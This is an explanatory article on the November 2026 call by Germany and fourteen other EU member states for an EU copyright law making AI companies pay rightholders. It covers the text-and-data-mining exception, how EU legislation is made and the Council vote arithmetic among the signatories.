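# The November 2026 call by Germany and fourteen other EU states for a new copyright law on AI

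## Copyright, generative AI and how the EU makes law

On 20 November 2026, at a meeting of EU culture ministers in Brussels, Germany and fourteen other member states asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a new law on copyright and generative AI. They want rightholders to receive fair payment when AI companies use their work. Generative AI systems produce text, images, music or video after learning from large collections of existing material. Rightholders are the authors, performers, publishers or producers who own the copyright or a related right in a work.

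Schlinger (2026), in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*, a report for the trade magazine MusikWoche, adds that the fifteen want the bill as soon as possible. Germany's minister of state for culture, Wolfram Weimer, drove the initiative at the meeting. Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, lists France, Poland and Spain among its supporters. The group numbered eleven in Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026), published on 17 November, and grew to fifteen within days. The states made their request in writing in the November note.

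### Training and output

In training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, using a collection of works. This usually means copying each work several times. If a novel is on a website, a crawler (a program that visits web pages automatically) makes the first copy by downloading the text to the developer's servers. Software then removes menus, advertising and duplicates, and stores the cleaned text in a dataset as a second copy. Next, it splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes each token as a number. The novel now also exists as a string of numbers, which anyone with the key could turn back into text. During training, computers load stretches of that string into memory, repeatedly if the developer goes through the dataset more than once.

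The model starts learning only at this point. It receives a stretch of the novel and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the next word is "harbour" and the model gave it a probability of 2%. The software computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 3.9 here and would be zero if the probability were 100%. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment changes almost nothing, but after trillions of tokens the model writes fluent prose. Many image generators learn by removing artificial noise from pictures instead, but the copying beforehand is much the same.

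The developer could now delete the dataset and keep only the model's internal numbers. Lawyers disagree about whether those numbers can themselves amount to a copy of the novel. Most works leave only a diffuse trace in them, but the model can reproduce some works in full or in long parts, especially those that appear many times in the dataset. This is called memorisation, and courts have begun to rule on it.

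Output is what the system produces for a user. The user types a request, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. In the simple case nobody opens the novel again. (Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, and then they do fetch and copy pages at that moment.)

The law treats training and output separately because copyright covers the particular expression in a work and leaves ideas, facts and styles free to use. Putting the whole novel into a dataset copies its expression, whatever the model later writes. A new sea story in the novelist's style usually copies nothing protected, even if the model could not have written it without the novel. Conversely, a company that has a music publisher's permission to train on song lyrics may still need further permission before its chatbot shows those lyrics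 to the public.

Copyright is territorial, so a country's law governs what people do in that country. A company can train its model in the United States and sell the service in Europe, and a European rightholder then has to argue over which law applied to the copying. The rightholder must also show that the work was in the dataset. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* that claimants mostly manage this only when the work is recognisable in the output. Cornelißen adds that the dispute so far has been mainly about training, whereas the German government now proposes to tie payment to output.

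### Permission, exceptions and payment

Copyright starts from an exclusive right of reproduction, which means that only the rightholder may copy the work or allow others to copy it. A 2001 EU directive defines reproduction very broadly, including temporary and partial copies. In the 2009 Infopaq case, the Court of Justice of the EU, the union's highest court, held that copying even eleven words from a newspaper article can count as reproduction if those words express the author's own intellectual creation. Downloading a novel and storing it in a dataset falls well within this definition.

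An exception to copyright allows people to use a work without permission. A critic, for example, may quote from a novel in a review. American courts apply an open-ended test, fair use, to technologies that legislators did not foresee. The EU instead has a closed list of exceptions, and member states cannot add to it. Even a listed exception applies only in special cases, and only where the use neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of the work nor unreasonably harms the rightholder. The important exception for AI is the 2019 one for text and data mining, which under certain conditions lets people copy works for automated analysis. A government that dislikes how this rule works has limited room to change it at home, which is a fairly strong practical reason to seek a change at EU level.

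Where no exception applies, the user needs a licence, which is permission on agreed terms, usually for a fee. The copyright holder can charge because it has the right to refuse. For example, a newspaper publisher might let an AI company train on its archive for five years for an annual fee.

A remuneration right entitles the rightholder to payment for a use but not to refuse it. The standard example is music on the radio. When a station plays a commercial recording, EU law entitles the performers and the record producer to a fee, but does not require that they be able to stop the broadcast. *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) uses the official name for this right, the "single equitable remuneration right", and reports that the Commission is asking how it works in practice in the same consultation that covers AI.

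A remuneration right can leave some rightsholders better off and others worse off. A novelist who does not want AI trained on her books at any price loses the power to refuse if the law replaces her exclusive right with a fee. For a session musician with no chance of negotiating with an AI company, the fee may be the only payment available. The company using the works gains certainty, since no individual owner can withhold permission. Setting the fee, whether through negotiation, a published tariff or a court, is likely to be the hard part because there are few earlier deals to use as a guide.

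Few authors could collect such sums alone, because chasing each payment would cost more than it brought in. A collecting society licenses the works of many rightholders together and shares out the fees. A café in Germany that plays background music pays one tariff to GEMA, the society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, instead of contacting every songwriter. GESAC is the umbrella body for Europe's collecting societies. Collecting societies often administer remuneration rights as well as licences, so they would probably administer a new right to payment from AI companies, and they have their own interest in how the EU designs it.

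### How an EU law comes about

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. Two bodies then amend and adopt it: the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, in which each national government has one minister. Different ministers attend depending on the subject, but the Council is legally a single body, which is why agriculture ministers were able to cast its final vote on the 2019 copyright directive.

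The Commission usually begins with a public consultation and a study of the likely effects, then publishes a bill. Parliament and the Council each work out the changes they want. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission in closed talks, called trilogues, to agree on a common text, which Parliament and the Council must both adopt. If they still disagree after the last of three possible readings, the bill fails. The Commission keeps some influence throughout because the Council generally needs unanimity to adopt an amendment that the Commission opposes.

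This process takes years. The Commission proposed the copyright directive in September 2016, negotiators reached a compromise in February 2019, and the Council gave its final approval that April. Germany voted in favour, and its government listed the rules on text and data mining among the urgently needed updates to the old framework. Member states then had until June 2021 to write the directive into national law.

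That last step was needed because it was a directive. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own national law, so a company in Germany follows the German Copyright Act and a company in Spain follows the Spanish one. These laws can differ in wording and sometimes in substance. A regulation applies in the same words throughout the EU, without the need for national laws. The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI systems, is a regulation. A new law on copyright and AI could take either form. A regulation would give companies a single text to follow. A directive would fit more easily into national copyright codes but would mean another wait while 27 parliaments act.

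Most votes in the Council require a qualified majority. At least 55% of member states, or fifteen of the 27, must vote in favour, and those states must together represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

A blocking minority is a group large enough to prevent this. Any thirteen states can form one, because only fourteen then remain. A smaller group can also form one if it holds more than 35% of the EU's population and includes at least four states, so three large countries cannot stop a law by themselves. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against, because an abstention adds nothing to either count.

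### What a note from member states can do

A note from governments does not start this procedure. At ministers' meetings, a government can use the agenda item "any other business" to raise a subject without seeking a decision. It sends in a short paper, the Council's secretariat circulates it to the other delegations, and a minister presents it. Other ministers may comment and the Commission may reply, but there is no vote.

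A paper from earlier in the year shows the form such calls take. Council of the EU's *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (2026), a three-page document dated 8 May, carries the Council's letterhead, but its heading describes it as information from eight states: Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Slovenia, Slovakia and Spain. The other nineteen member states had not agreed to it. Most of the text quotes a European Parliament resolution, and at the end the eight governments draw attention to the need for a thorough assessment of EU copyright law and ask for an exchange of views. Culture ministers debated the 2019 directive on 12 May, according to Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI*. The debate did not change the law, but Spain's minister, Ernest Urtasun, used it to list three legal questions that he considered central.

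The EU treaties provide for a more formal request. The Council, by a simple majority of fourteen states, can ask the Commission to submit a proposal, and Parliament can do so by a majority of its members. The Commission may refuse, but it must then give its reasons. A note under "any other business" does not create that duty.

The meeting on 20 November did not change what AI companies may lawfully copy. Hesse notes that the initiative creates no concrete new obligations for AI providers, because the Commission would first have to present a bill, which would then have to go through the whole legislative procedure.

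A note has political value because it shows the Commission, before it drafts a bill, which governments would probably support one and roughly what they want in it. Signing a note does not commit a government to vote for the bill later, and it is much easier for governments to agree that there should be a law than to agree on its text.

On 3 December 2026 thirteen states, again on Germany's initiative, called for a change in the copyright rules that would make AI companies pay creators, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) and 24 Orë's *Trembëdhjetë vende të BE-së kërkojnë që kompanitë e inteligjencës artificiale të paguajnë* (2026). The governments' demands had already grown stronger between May, when the eight wanted an assessment of the existing law, and November, when the fifteen wanted a bill.

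## What the member states asked for in November 2026

Luca Bertuzzi broke the news of the November note in Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) on Tuesday 17 November, three days before the culture ministers were due to meet. Schlinger quotes the slogan from Brussels on the day of the meeting as "time to act". The full text of the note was not available, so the demands described below come from a statement by Wolfram Weimer's office and from press reports.

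### The meeting of 20 November

Ireland chaired the meeting because it held the Council's rotating presidency. The most detailed account of the agenda is Ministerul Culturii's *Comunicat de presă* (2026), a press release from Romania's culture ministry. The ministers approved a work plan for EU cultural policy from 2027 to 2030 and discussed the proposed EU Kids Act, a regulation to protect children online. They also considered a progress report on the European Capitals of Culture.

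Germany presented the copyright item under "any other business". Under the same heading, Germany had also joined France and Poland in an item on Europe's cultural sovereignty, and Spain and France in one on cooperation between public broadcasters.

Romania spoke in favour of all three. On copyright, its delegation, led by the culture minister Ioana Ciocan, asked for effective protection for creators and other rightholders, including real transparency about the use of protected works in training. It also wanted a fair balance between protecting creative work and supporting innovation. The ministry's summary mentions neither payment nor a new law, which were Germany's two main points.

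Neither Schlinger nor Hesse nor Romania's Ministerul Culturii reports a reply from the Commission. The ministers held this session in public, and the Romanian ministry says the full video is on the Council's website. The written record will probably contain little detail. When France, supported by five other states, raised the future of European university alliances at the equivalent meeting a year earlier, the minutes recorded only that the Council "took note of the information" (Council of the EU, 2025).

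### Weimer's case for payment

The German government announced the result in a press release titled *14 EU-Staaten schließen sich deutscher Initiative zum Schutz des digitalen Raums an* ("14 EU states join German initiative to protect the digital space"). According to its subtitle, Weimer gives the highest priority to both strong copyright and the protection of minors in the media. He took both issues to Brussels, where, Hesse reports, he also repeated his wish for TikTok to have European owners.

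On copyright, Schlinger quotes Weimer as saying, "Creative diversity must not be a free raw material for the AI industry." Weimer called this diversity the product of work, talent and passion, and argued that anyone who uses it has to respect it and therefore pay appropriately. He wanted above all transparency, strong copyright and fair competition, so that the people who make content don't end up with nothing.

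Weimer's principle is that the AI industry should pay for creative work because it profits from it. This is broader than current copyright law. If a developer lawfully trains a model on novels and the model then writes a story that copies no one's sentences, the novelists have no claim under copyright, but they have a fairly good one under Weimer's principle.

The obvious objection is that human writers also learn from other people's books and owe at most the price of the book. Weimer could answer that a human reader does not copy millions of works and then sell a service that competes with their authors. How far one accepts this answer depends largely on whether one objects to the copying or to the competition. A licence for training is the remedy for the copying, but a charge on the finished service makes more sense if the problem is competition, even for a company that trained its model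 abroad. The phrase "fair conditions of competition" could refer to human creators competing with machines or to AI companies that pay competing with those that do not, so it does not settle the question.

### A bill as soon as possible

The states' central request is for a legislative proposal to strengthen copyright in the age of AI, as Weimer's office puts it in Schlinger's report. *15 EU-Staaten wollen Urheberrecht an KI-Zeitalter anpassen* (2026), a German news report from the day of the meeting, describes the request in almost the same words. Both reports include the phrase "as soon as possible", but neither gives a date. Neither specifies whether the states want a directive or a regulation, or whether it should amend the 2019 copyright directive or be separate from it.

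The eight governments had not gone as far as asking for a bill in their May paper. However, GESAC (2026), which had an interest in a strong result, described the ministers' discussion that month as a call for a "rapid and ambitious" policy response.

The Commission had already begun its own work on copyright. LIBER (2026), the association of European research libraries, notes that on 13 May the Commission called for evidence on an expected "targeted initiative" for a better copyright environment for European creativity and innovation. A second consultation, which also covered AI, closed on 3 November, two weeks before the November note became known. Weimer's office used nearly the same phrase, a "better copyright environment for creativity and innovation in Europe", when it explained the states' request.

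The wording suggests that the fifteen states were trying to steer work already under way. That would make their request more modest than a demand for a new project, and more likely to succeed. But a Commission "initiative" can be either a bill or something like a recommendation or guidance, neither of which would bind AI companies. By asking for a legislative proposal, the states were ruling out those non-binding options.

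### Appropriate payment

Hesse attributes the demand for payment to the participating states as a group, but attributes the calls for transparency and better enforcement only to Weimer. All fifteen states may well have agreed to the whole list, but the evidence of agreement is strongest for payment.

Weimer's office says the problem is that AI draws very substantially on creative work, and Europe has no framework that ensures appropriate payment for it. A 2025 Council of the EU paper, in which the Danish presidency summarised governments' answers to questions on the subject, describes in more detail the use of people's works, images, voices and performances in synthetic media and generative AI, often without consent or payment. Reports of the November note focus on payment and hardly mention consent, although a call for "strong copyright" could cover both.

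The word "appropriate" (*angemessen*) leaves open what a company would owe. German law uses the term in at least two ways. An author who licenses a novel to a publisher, and who is free to refuse the deal, can insist on appropriate remuneration. Where no collective agreement applies, the German Copyright Act measures this by what is customary and fair in the trade. The German text of EU law uses the same expression for performers' radio fees, which are a remuneration right, meaning that performers must be paid but cannot refuse the use. A bill could satisfy the demand by following either model.

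Custom is not much help with the amount, since the Danish presidency's paper found that contracts in this area are still limited and fragmented.

Even if everyone agreed on a total, dividing it would be contentious. If AI companies paid €100 million a year for ten million works, an equal split would give each work €10, whether it was a novel that took four years or a holiday photograph. Payment by length would favour encyclopaedias over poems. Payment by influence on the output would be hard to calculate, though it sounds fairest, because methods for tracing an answer back to particular training works are still approximate and are expensive to run on large models. Governments would also have to decide whether the developer or the company offering the service pays, and whether anything is due for models that already exist. Germany's output payment would settle some of these questions, but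 the reports do not show that the other fourteen states have committed to it.

### Transparency about training data

Hesse reports that Weimer wants more transparency about training data to help rightholders who cannot tell whether a developer used their work. The AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, so the question is how much more he wants them to disclose.

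"More transparency" could mean several arrangements, which differ greatly in their burden on developers and their usefulness to rights holders. For example, a photographer who sells her pictures through an agency might learn from a list of crawled websites that a developer visited the agency's site, but not whether it kept any of her photographs. She could find that out from a list of every file, but that list would have billions of entries and would also show competitors how the developer assembled its dataset. Alternatively, a public authority could search a confidential register on her behalf.

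How much detail is needed depends on how AI companies pay. A photographer who wants to sue or negotiate on her own needs to know whether a company used her pictures. If AI companies instead paid a flat charge to a collecting society, she would not have to prove that a particular company used her work, but the society would still want usage data to divide the money sensibly.

### Enforcement of existing rights

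According to Hesse's report, Weimer asked for better ways to enforce existing copyright. The Danish presidency's paper calls enforcement a central challenge and explains why governments see a problem: creators have limited means to detect, monitor or act on infringements, so they have little practical ability to protect their rights.

The reports do not specify which tools the states want. A law could let judges order a developer to disclose its dataset, or require the developer to prove that a work was not in the dataset once the claimant has produced some evidence that it was. It could also let a public authority fine developers, which would help people who cannot afford a lawsuit. Each option would shift costs and risks from rightholders to AI companies, though by quite different amounts.

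Better enforcement also helps only where somebody has broken the law. A developer who copied a novel under the text-and-data-mining exception and met its conditions has not infringed copyright, so even perfect enforcement could leave many authors unpaid. This is probably the best argument for treating payment as a separate demand that needs new legislation, while applying the present rules more strictly could meet at least part of the demand for enforcement.

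### Continued lawful access for AI companies

Hesse reports that the states also want AI companies to still be able to access protected content lawfully. They are presumably concerned that European developers need large amounts of good material and would lose ground if they had to negotiate separately for every page. Romania's request for balance with innovation suggests the same concern.

The phrase has two plausible readings. The states may want to keep the current text-and-data-mining exception, which already requires "lawful access" and lets a company copy works it can reach legally, for example on an open website or through a subscription. Companies would then go on copying without asking, and the payment would have to come from a remuneration right or some kind of charge. Alternatively, the phrase may mean that a company gets lawful access by buying a licence. Rightholders would then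 regain the power to refuse, and the exception would shrink or disappear for generative AI.

The word "still" supports the first reading, since companies that rely on the exception today need no licence. Weimer's call for a strong copyright fits the second reading better. The published accounts do not make clear which the states mean.

Leaving this open may have made the November note easier to support. Most of the governments that responded to the Danish presidency in 2025 wanted immediate further action, but a few urged caution about new measures on transparency and licensing. A cautious government can read the passage on access as a promise that training in Europe will remain practical. The Commission will have to choose between the two readings when it drafts a bill.

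## Which states signed, and whether they could win a vote

The first eleven signatories of the November note were Germany, Spain, Poland, Austria, Cyprus, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia. Four more states had joined by the time the culture ministers met on 20 November. Schlinger names France and the Netherlands among the fifteen. The identity of the other two is unclear.

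Greece is a likely candidate for one of the two unidentified signatories because it co-sponsored the May 2026 paper. Romania is another because its delegation spoke in favour on 20 November, although a government can support an item without signing it. Italy, Hungary and Latvia have previously taken similar positions. Which two signed makes a large difference to the population count in a vote, because Italy has about 59 million inhabitants and Latvia fewer than two million.

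### From applying the law to changing it

Hungary held the Council presidency in the second half of 2024 and sent every member state a questionnaire on generative AI and copyright. Twenty replied. According to the presidency's summary, *Policy questionnaire on the relationship between generative Artificial Intelligence and copyright* (Council of the European Union, 2024), most governments that expressed a view thought EU legislation on the subject was unnecessary at that stage and wanted to apply and monitor the existing rules first. Several others already expected that the EU would need a law later.

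The governments were less content with the existing rules than this suggests. According to the summary's main findings, most respondents thought AI training went beyond the text-and-data-mining exception, though the more detailed section mentions only "a significant portion" of them. Many complained that rightholders could not check whether developers respected an opt-out. Some supported a remuneration scheme, while others wanted evidence of a market failure before the EU limited anyone's exclusive rights. One of the sceptics suggested that, if there had to be a scheme, it could be linked to AI output, which is close to what the German government now proposes.

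Some governments may have changed their minds between 2024 and 2026, but the numbers do not prove that any did. If eleven of the twenty respondents opposed a law in 2024, the other sixteen member states either held another view or had not replied, and all fifteen signatories could have come from those sixteen.

The culture ministers' papers show a clearer shift. In May 2025 Hungary, Italy, Portugal and Spain presented a paper on protecting copyright and "ensuring transparency under the AI Act", a law the EU had already passed (Council of the European Union, *Draft minutes*, 2025). France supported them orally. A year later, eight states presented a paper asking for an assessment of copyright law itself, and at least seven of them signed the request for a bill in November. Of the thirteen signatories known by name, only Spain and Portugal had sponsored both earlier papers.

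Governments were probably closer to supporting a bill than the call for an assessment suggests. GESAC reports that in May Spain already wanted transparency duties beyond those in the AI Act, and such duties would be hard to impose without legislation. Croatia, which had not sponsored the paper, called in the same debate for a "fast and targeted" revision of EU law, according to Agence Europe.

Spain had also tried to act at home. In 2024 its government drafted a royal decree on extended collective licences for training general-purpose AI models. Such a licence lets a collecting society license the works of people who never joined it, unless they object. Creators' groups protested, and the government dropped the plan in January 2025. Cullen International's *Initiatives to protect the creative sector* (2025), a comparison by a firm that tracks regulation, lists Spain's measure as withdrawn.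 This failure may have made an EU law more attractive to Spain. Most governments had told Hungary that a patchwork of national rules would be counterproductive.

### France's late arrival

France, the largest of the late signatories, had shown little sign of support six months earlier. In *AI and Copyright*, a report for the French trade publication Electron Libre, Szczepanski (2026) writes that France took little part in a debate of almost an hour on 12 May and that its culture minister was absent.

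The official record is consistent with this account. For the copyright item, the Council of the European Union's *Draft minutes* (2026) list only the eight sponsors, whereas for a Slovak item on child safety the day before, they list thirteen supporters, including France. However, the copyright entry also leaves out Croatia and Latvia, which both spoke on the item according to Agence Europe, so France's absence from it is weak evidence that France stayed silent.

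Lack of French interest in the subject is an unlikely explanation. In December 2025 a group of French senators led by Laure Darcos introduced a bill under which a court would presume that an AI developer used an author's work if some indication made that plausible. The developer would then have to prove that it did not. A photographer, for example, could show that the developer's crawler visited her website, or that its image generator produces pictures with a distorted version of her watermark.

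Some governments had suggested a presumption of this kind in their replies to Hungary. The main argument for it is that the developer has records the photographer lacks. An argument against it is that proving a work is absent from billions of files is difficult, and may be impossible for a developer that has deleted its dataset. Some companies would therefore pay for works they never used, or settle weak claims because a trial would cost more.

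Like other enforcement tools, the presumption doesn't help against a developer that met the conditions of the text-and-data-mining exception. France can probably change its rules of evidence without waiting for the EU, but it can't narrow that exception by itself, so it has a reason to pursue both the national bill and the November note. This doesn't explain why France was so quiet in May. It may have wanted to protect its own AI companies, but that is only one possible reason.

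### The states outside the group

Ireland's absence reveals little about its position, because it held the presidency. The state holding the presidency is supposed to act as a neutral broker and normally leaves such papers to others. Poland held it in May 2025 and Cyprus in May 2026, and neither sponsored the copyright paper presented during its term, but both signed in November. Ireland's term ends on 31 December 2026, so its position in 2027 will be more informative. It has reason to be cautious, since several large American technology companies run their European business from Dublin. Cullen International lists an expert working group in Ireland but no national bill.

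Italy would be the most valuable state to recruit, unless it is already one of the two unidentified signatories. It co-sponsored the May 2025 paper but has since adopted a national AI law that applies the existing text-and-data-mining rules to AI models. The law suggests that the Italian government finds the current text-and-data-mining exception acceptable, though Italy could still support payment at EU level.

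Latvia told the other ministers in May that the current framework doesn't address generative models, and Greece said that AI must serve people. Both would probably be easy to persuade. Romania wants any protection to be balanced against innovation.

It is harder to tell where Belgium, Finland and Sweden stand. All three recently joined Denmark, France and the Netherlands in asking the Commission for copyright legislation on another subject. *Joint letter regarding the need for a legislative proposal* (Dermagne, Engel-Schmidt, Multala and colleagues, 2024) objects that European broadcasters and other users may have to pay performers and producers from countries that pay Europeans nothing in return. A government can want that problem solved and still oppose new charges on AI companies. Bulgaria, Czechia, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Malta have no known public position on the November note.

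### The appeal of 3 December

The news agency AFP counted thirteen states behind the appeal of 3 December, again led by Germany. According to Teraz.sk's Slovak report, *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026), the states asked the Commission to consider a statutory right to remuneration for creators whose works are used to develop AI. Jornal de Brasília's *Treze países da UE pedem que empresas de IA remunerem criadores* (2026) mentions artists, writers and musicians as recipients.

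It is unclear which thirteen states signed and whether they acted at a Council meeting or wrote to the Commission. Thirteen of the November note's signatories are known by name, but the matching number is no reason to assume that they are the same states.

In November the fifteen states asked for a bill that would ensure appropriate payment, and left the method open. The new appeal, from thirteen states, names a method but only asks the Commission to consider it. If the thirteen were all among the fifteen, the two missing states may want payment without a statutory right, perhaps because they prefer licences. It could equally be that two ministries did not approve the text in time.

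The reported wording also ties the payment to the use of works in developing AI, whereas the German government's output payment would apply when a service generates content in the EU. Germany led both efforts, so either it sees the two as compatible or it accepted a more conventional formula to keep its partners' support.

### Counting the votes

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put the EU's population at 450.4 million on 1 January 2025, so the fifteen states needed for a qualified majority must together have about 292.8 million inhabitants. The table uses Eurostat's figures for the same date. The Council sets its own population figures for votes each year, and these can differ slightly from Eurostat's.

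| State | Population (millions) | Sponsored the May 2026 paper | Vote on the 2019 copyright directive |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Germany | 83.6 | yes | for |
| Spain | 49.1 | yes | for |
| Poland | 36.5 | no | against |
| Portugal | 10.7 | yes | for |
| Austria | 9.2 | yes | for |
| Denmark | 6.0 | no | for |
| Slovakia | 5.4 | yes | for |
| Croatia | 3.9 | no | for |
| Slovenia | 2.1 | yes | abstained |
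| Estonia | 1.4 | yes | abstained |
| Cyprus | 1.0 | no | for |
| **First eleven** | **208.9** | | |
| France | 68.6 | no | for |
| Netherlands | 18.0 | no | against |
| **Thirteen known by name** | **295.5** | | |

The first eleven states could not have passed a law on their own, since they make up 41% of the member states and 46.4% of the population. Together they could have blocked a bill that weakened copyright, because they hold well over the 35% of the population needed to do so. The Commission therefore had reason to take them seriously even before France joined.

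France and the Netherlands bring the population to 295.5 million, or 65.6%. That is 2.7 million more than required, a margin slightly smaller than the population of Lithuania. The thirteen states are still two short of the required fifteen, so the group needs the two unidentified signatories to reach that number. Their populations also determine how far the group exceeds the population threshold.

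| Coalition | States | Population (millions) | Share of EU population | Qualified majority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| First eleven | 11 | 208.9 | 46.4% | no |
| Thirteen known by name | 13 | 295.5 | 65.6% | no |
| Fifteen, if the other two are Luxembourg and Malta | 15 | 296.8 | 65.9% | yes |
| Fifteen, if they are Greece and Romania | 15 | 324.9 | 72.1% | yes |
| Fifteen, if they are Italy and Romania | 15 | 373.4 | 82.9% | yes |

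On paper, the fifteen have a qualified majority whichever states the other two are, provided that none of the first eleven dropped out. But fifteen is the minimum number of states required. If Cyprus abstained, the remaining fourteen would lose, even if they included Italy and represented more than 80% of the population. To be safe, a bill would need support from a few more states, which could be small.

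Population matters more if a large state leaves. Without France, the twelve other named signatories have 50.4% of the EU's population. Adding Greece and Romania would raise that to only 56.9%, so the group would need Italy or several medium-sized states to replace France.

### Why a signature is not a vote

The calculation assumes that all fifteen governments that want a bill would vote for the final text. A government that signed to strengthen authors' rights might vote against a text that replaces the right to refuse with a small fee.

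The April 2019 vote on the copyright directive shows that states can disagree over the details of a copyright law. Nineteen of the then 28 member states voted in favour. Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Luxembourg voted against, while Belgium, Estonia and Slovenia abstained. Four of the thirteen named signatories of the November note did not vote for that directive, the last big copyright law. If those four did the same again, the other nine named signatories would hold only 52.7% of the population.

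Five of the six opponents explained their opposition in a joint statement, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on copyright* (2019). They supported the directive's aims but thought it favoured rightholders too much over citizens and companies, lacked legal clarity and might hinder innovation. Estonia had similar doubts about balance and added that its newly elected parliament had not yet been able to take a position.

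These votes are only a rough guide to the next one. The public dispute in 2019 was mainly about whether platforms such as YouTube would have to filter uploads, and text and data mining received much less attention. Governments have also changed. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul part of the directive and lost in 2022, but a different coalition has governed the country since December 2023. Still, a government could use the same objections about balance and innovation, almost word for word, against a charge on AI companies.

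Germany voted yes in 2019 but issued a statement regretting the platform rules and promising to examine several ways of getting creators paid. These included converting exclusive rights into claims to remuneration and obliging rightholders to grant licences on reasonable terms. Germany was therefore interested in payment without a veto for each rightholder before the dispute over generative AI began.

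The ministers who signed may also have little control over the negotiations. In 2024, Hungary sent its summary to the Council's working party on copyright, which prepares meetings of the ministers responsible for competitiveness rather than culture. The ministry responsible for copyright also differs between countries. Belgium's economy minister, Sweden's justice minister and the Dutch minister for legal protection signed the letter by Dermagne and colleagues, alongside culture ministers from Denmark, Finland and France. An economy ministry that worries about AI investment may interpret "appropriate payment" differently from a culture ministry.

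Germany's justice ministry is responsible for copyright, so Weimer cannot decide the country's vote alone. When German coalition partners disagree on an EU law, the government often abstains, which people in Brussels call the "German vote". If Germany abstained on this law, it would fail unless states outside the group of fifteen voted for it. Even if Italy and Romania were the two unidentified signatories, the other fourteen signatories would hold 64.3% of the population and narrowly miss both thresholds.

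## The text-and-data-mining exception and its opt-out

The governments behind the November note say that AI companies should still have lawful access to protected works, a reference to Articles 3 and 4 of the European Union's copyright directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019). These articles allow people to copy works for text and data mining without asking the rightholder. Article 3 applies to research bodies, and Article 4 applies to anyone, including AI companies, unless the rightholder opts out.

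Both articles permit only copying works and extracting data from protected databases. They do not permit communicating a work to the public, so they do not cover a chatbot that shows its users a protected passage.

### Who may copy, and who may refuse

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, public libraries, museums and archives | Anyone |
| Purpose | Text and data mining for scientific research | Text and data mining for any purpose |
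| Access | Works to which the body has lawful access | Lawfully accessible works |
| How long copies may stay in storage | As long as the research needs them, including for checking results, with appropriate security | As long as the mining needs them |
| Can the rightholder opt out? | No | Yes |
| Can a contract forbid the mining? | No | Yes |
| Includes computer programs | No | Yes |
| Payment to the rightholder | None | None |

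The directive's recitals are numbered explanations that come before its articles and guide their interpretation but do not create rules. They describe lawful access broadly. It includes access through a subscription or an open-access licence, and access to anything freely available online.

The definition of a research organisation makes it hard for companies to use Article 3 through a subsidiary. A university, institute or hospital qualifies if it is non-profit, puts all its profits back into research or has a public-interest mission. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to the results. Recital 11 allows a university to work with private partners and use their mining tools. Wyber (2026), in *Choose Europe*, a post for the library campaign Knowledge Rights 21, complains that EU law leaves out commercial partners, so researchers must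 buy a second licence for material they can already read. The complaint can be true despite recital 11, because a partner that helps the university does not gain a right to copy for its own purposes.

If a university and a drug company subscribe to the same chemistry journals under contracts that forbid text mining, only the university can mine them. Article 7(1) makes such a term unenforceable where it conflicts with Article 3, but it does not mention Article 4, so the drug company has to obey its contract. The publisher may still protect its servers against the university's mining, for example by checking logins, but only as far as their security requires. The legislators feared that licence terms would stop researchers from mining what they could lawfully read, and that Europe would fall behind in research. Outside research, they wanted rightholders to remain able to sell licences, and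 few companies will pay for permission they don't need. Wyber adds that publishers' contracts increasingly try to block even non-commercial mining, against EU law.

Neither article provides for payment. Under recital 17, member states should not introduce compensation for uses under the two exceptions, on the grounds that such use is limited to scientific research and the harm to rightholders would be minimal. That reasoning fits Article 3 but not Article 4, under which a company may copy millions of works to build a commercial product. The recital's conclusion nevertheless covers both, whereas the directive lets member states compensate rightholders when schools use their works in digital teaching. A government that attached a payment to Article 4 in its own law would therefore risk breaching the directive.

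### Whether training counts as mining

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 4 covers training generative models. If it does not, developers need a licence for every protected work they copy in the EU, whether or not the rightholder has opted out.

The best argument that the exception covers AI training is its definition of text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Training fits this definition well because the software processes text automatically, measures how words follow one another and stores the result as numbers. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a blog post defending the exception, applies the definition both to collecting a dataset and to copying it during training. Most commercial mining serves some product, and recital 18 mentions the development of new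 applications among the uses of mining, which weakens the objection that developers want a product that writes rather than information for its own sake.

Supporters also point to the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models to respect Article 4 opt-outs. The duty would have little purpose if Article 4 had nothing to do with training such models. The Act does not settle the matter, though W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol*, a technical standard for opting out, treats it as having done so. The Act did not amend the directive, and the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) says that under the relevant recital, providers need permission if they want to mine works whose owners have opted out. That condition leaves open whether everything that happens in training is mining. Still, the European Parliament and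 the Council passed both laws, and a court would probably give weight to how they understood the exception in 2024.

The drafting history supports the other side. The European Commission's original proposal, *Vorschlag für eine Richtlinie über das Urheberrecht im digitalen Binnenmarkt* (2016), covered mining for scientific research. Negotiators added the general exception during the talks, which ended on 13 February 2019 according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* (2019). OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early model that could write passable paragraphs, the next day, so the negotiators can hardly have considered how generative AI would affect authors.

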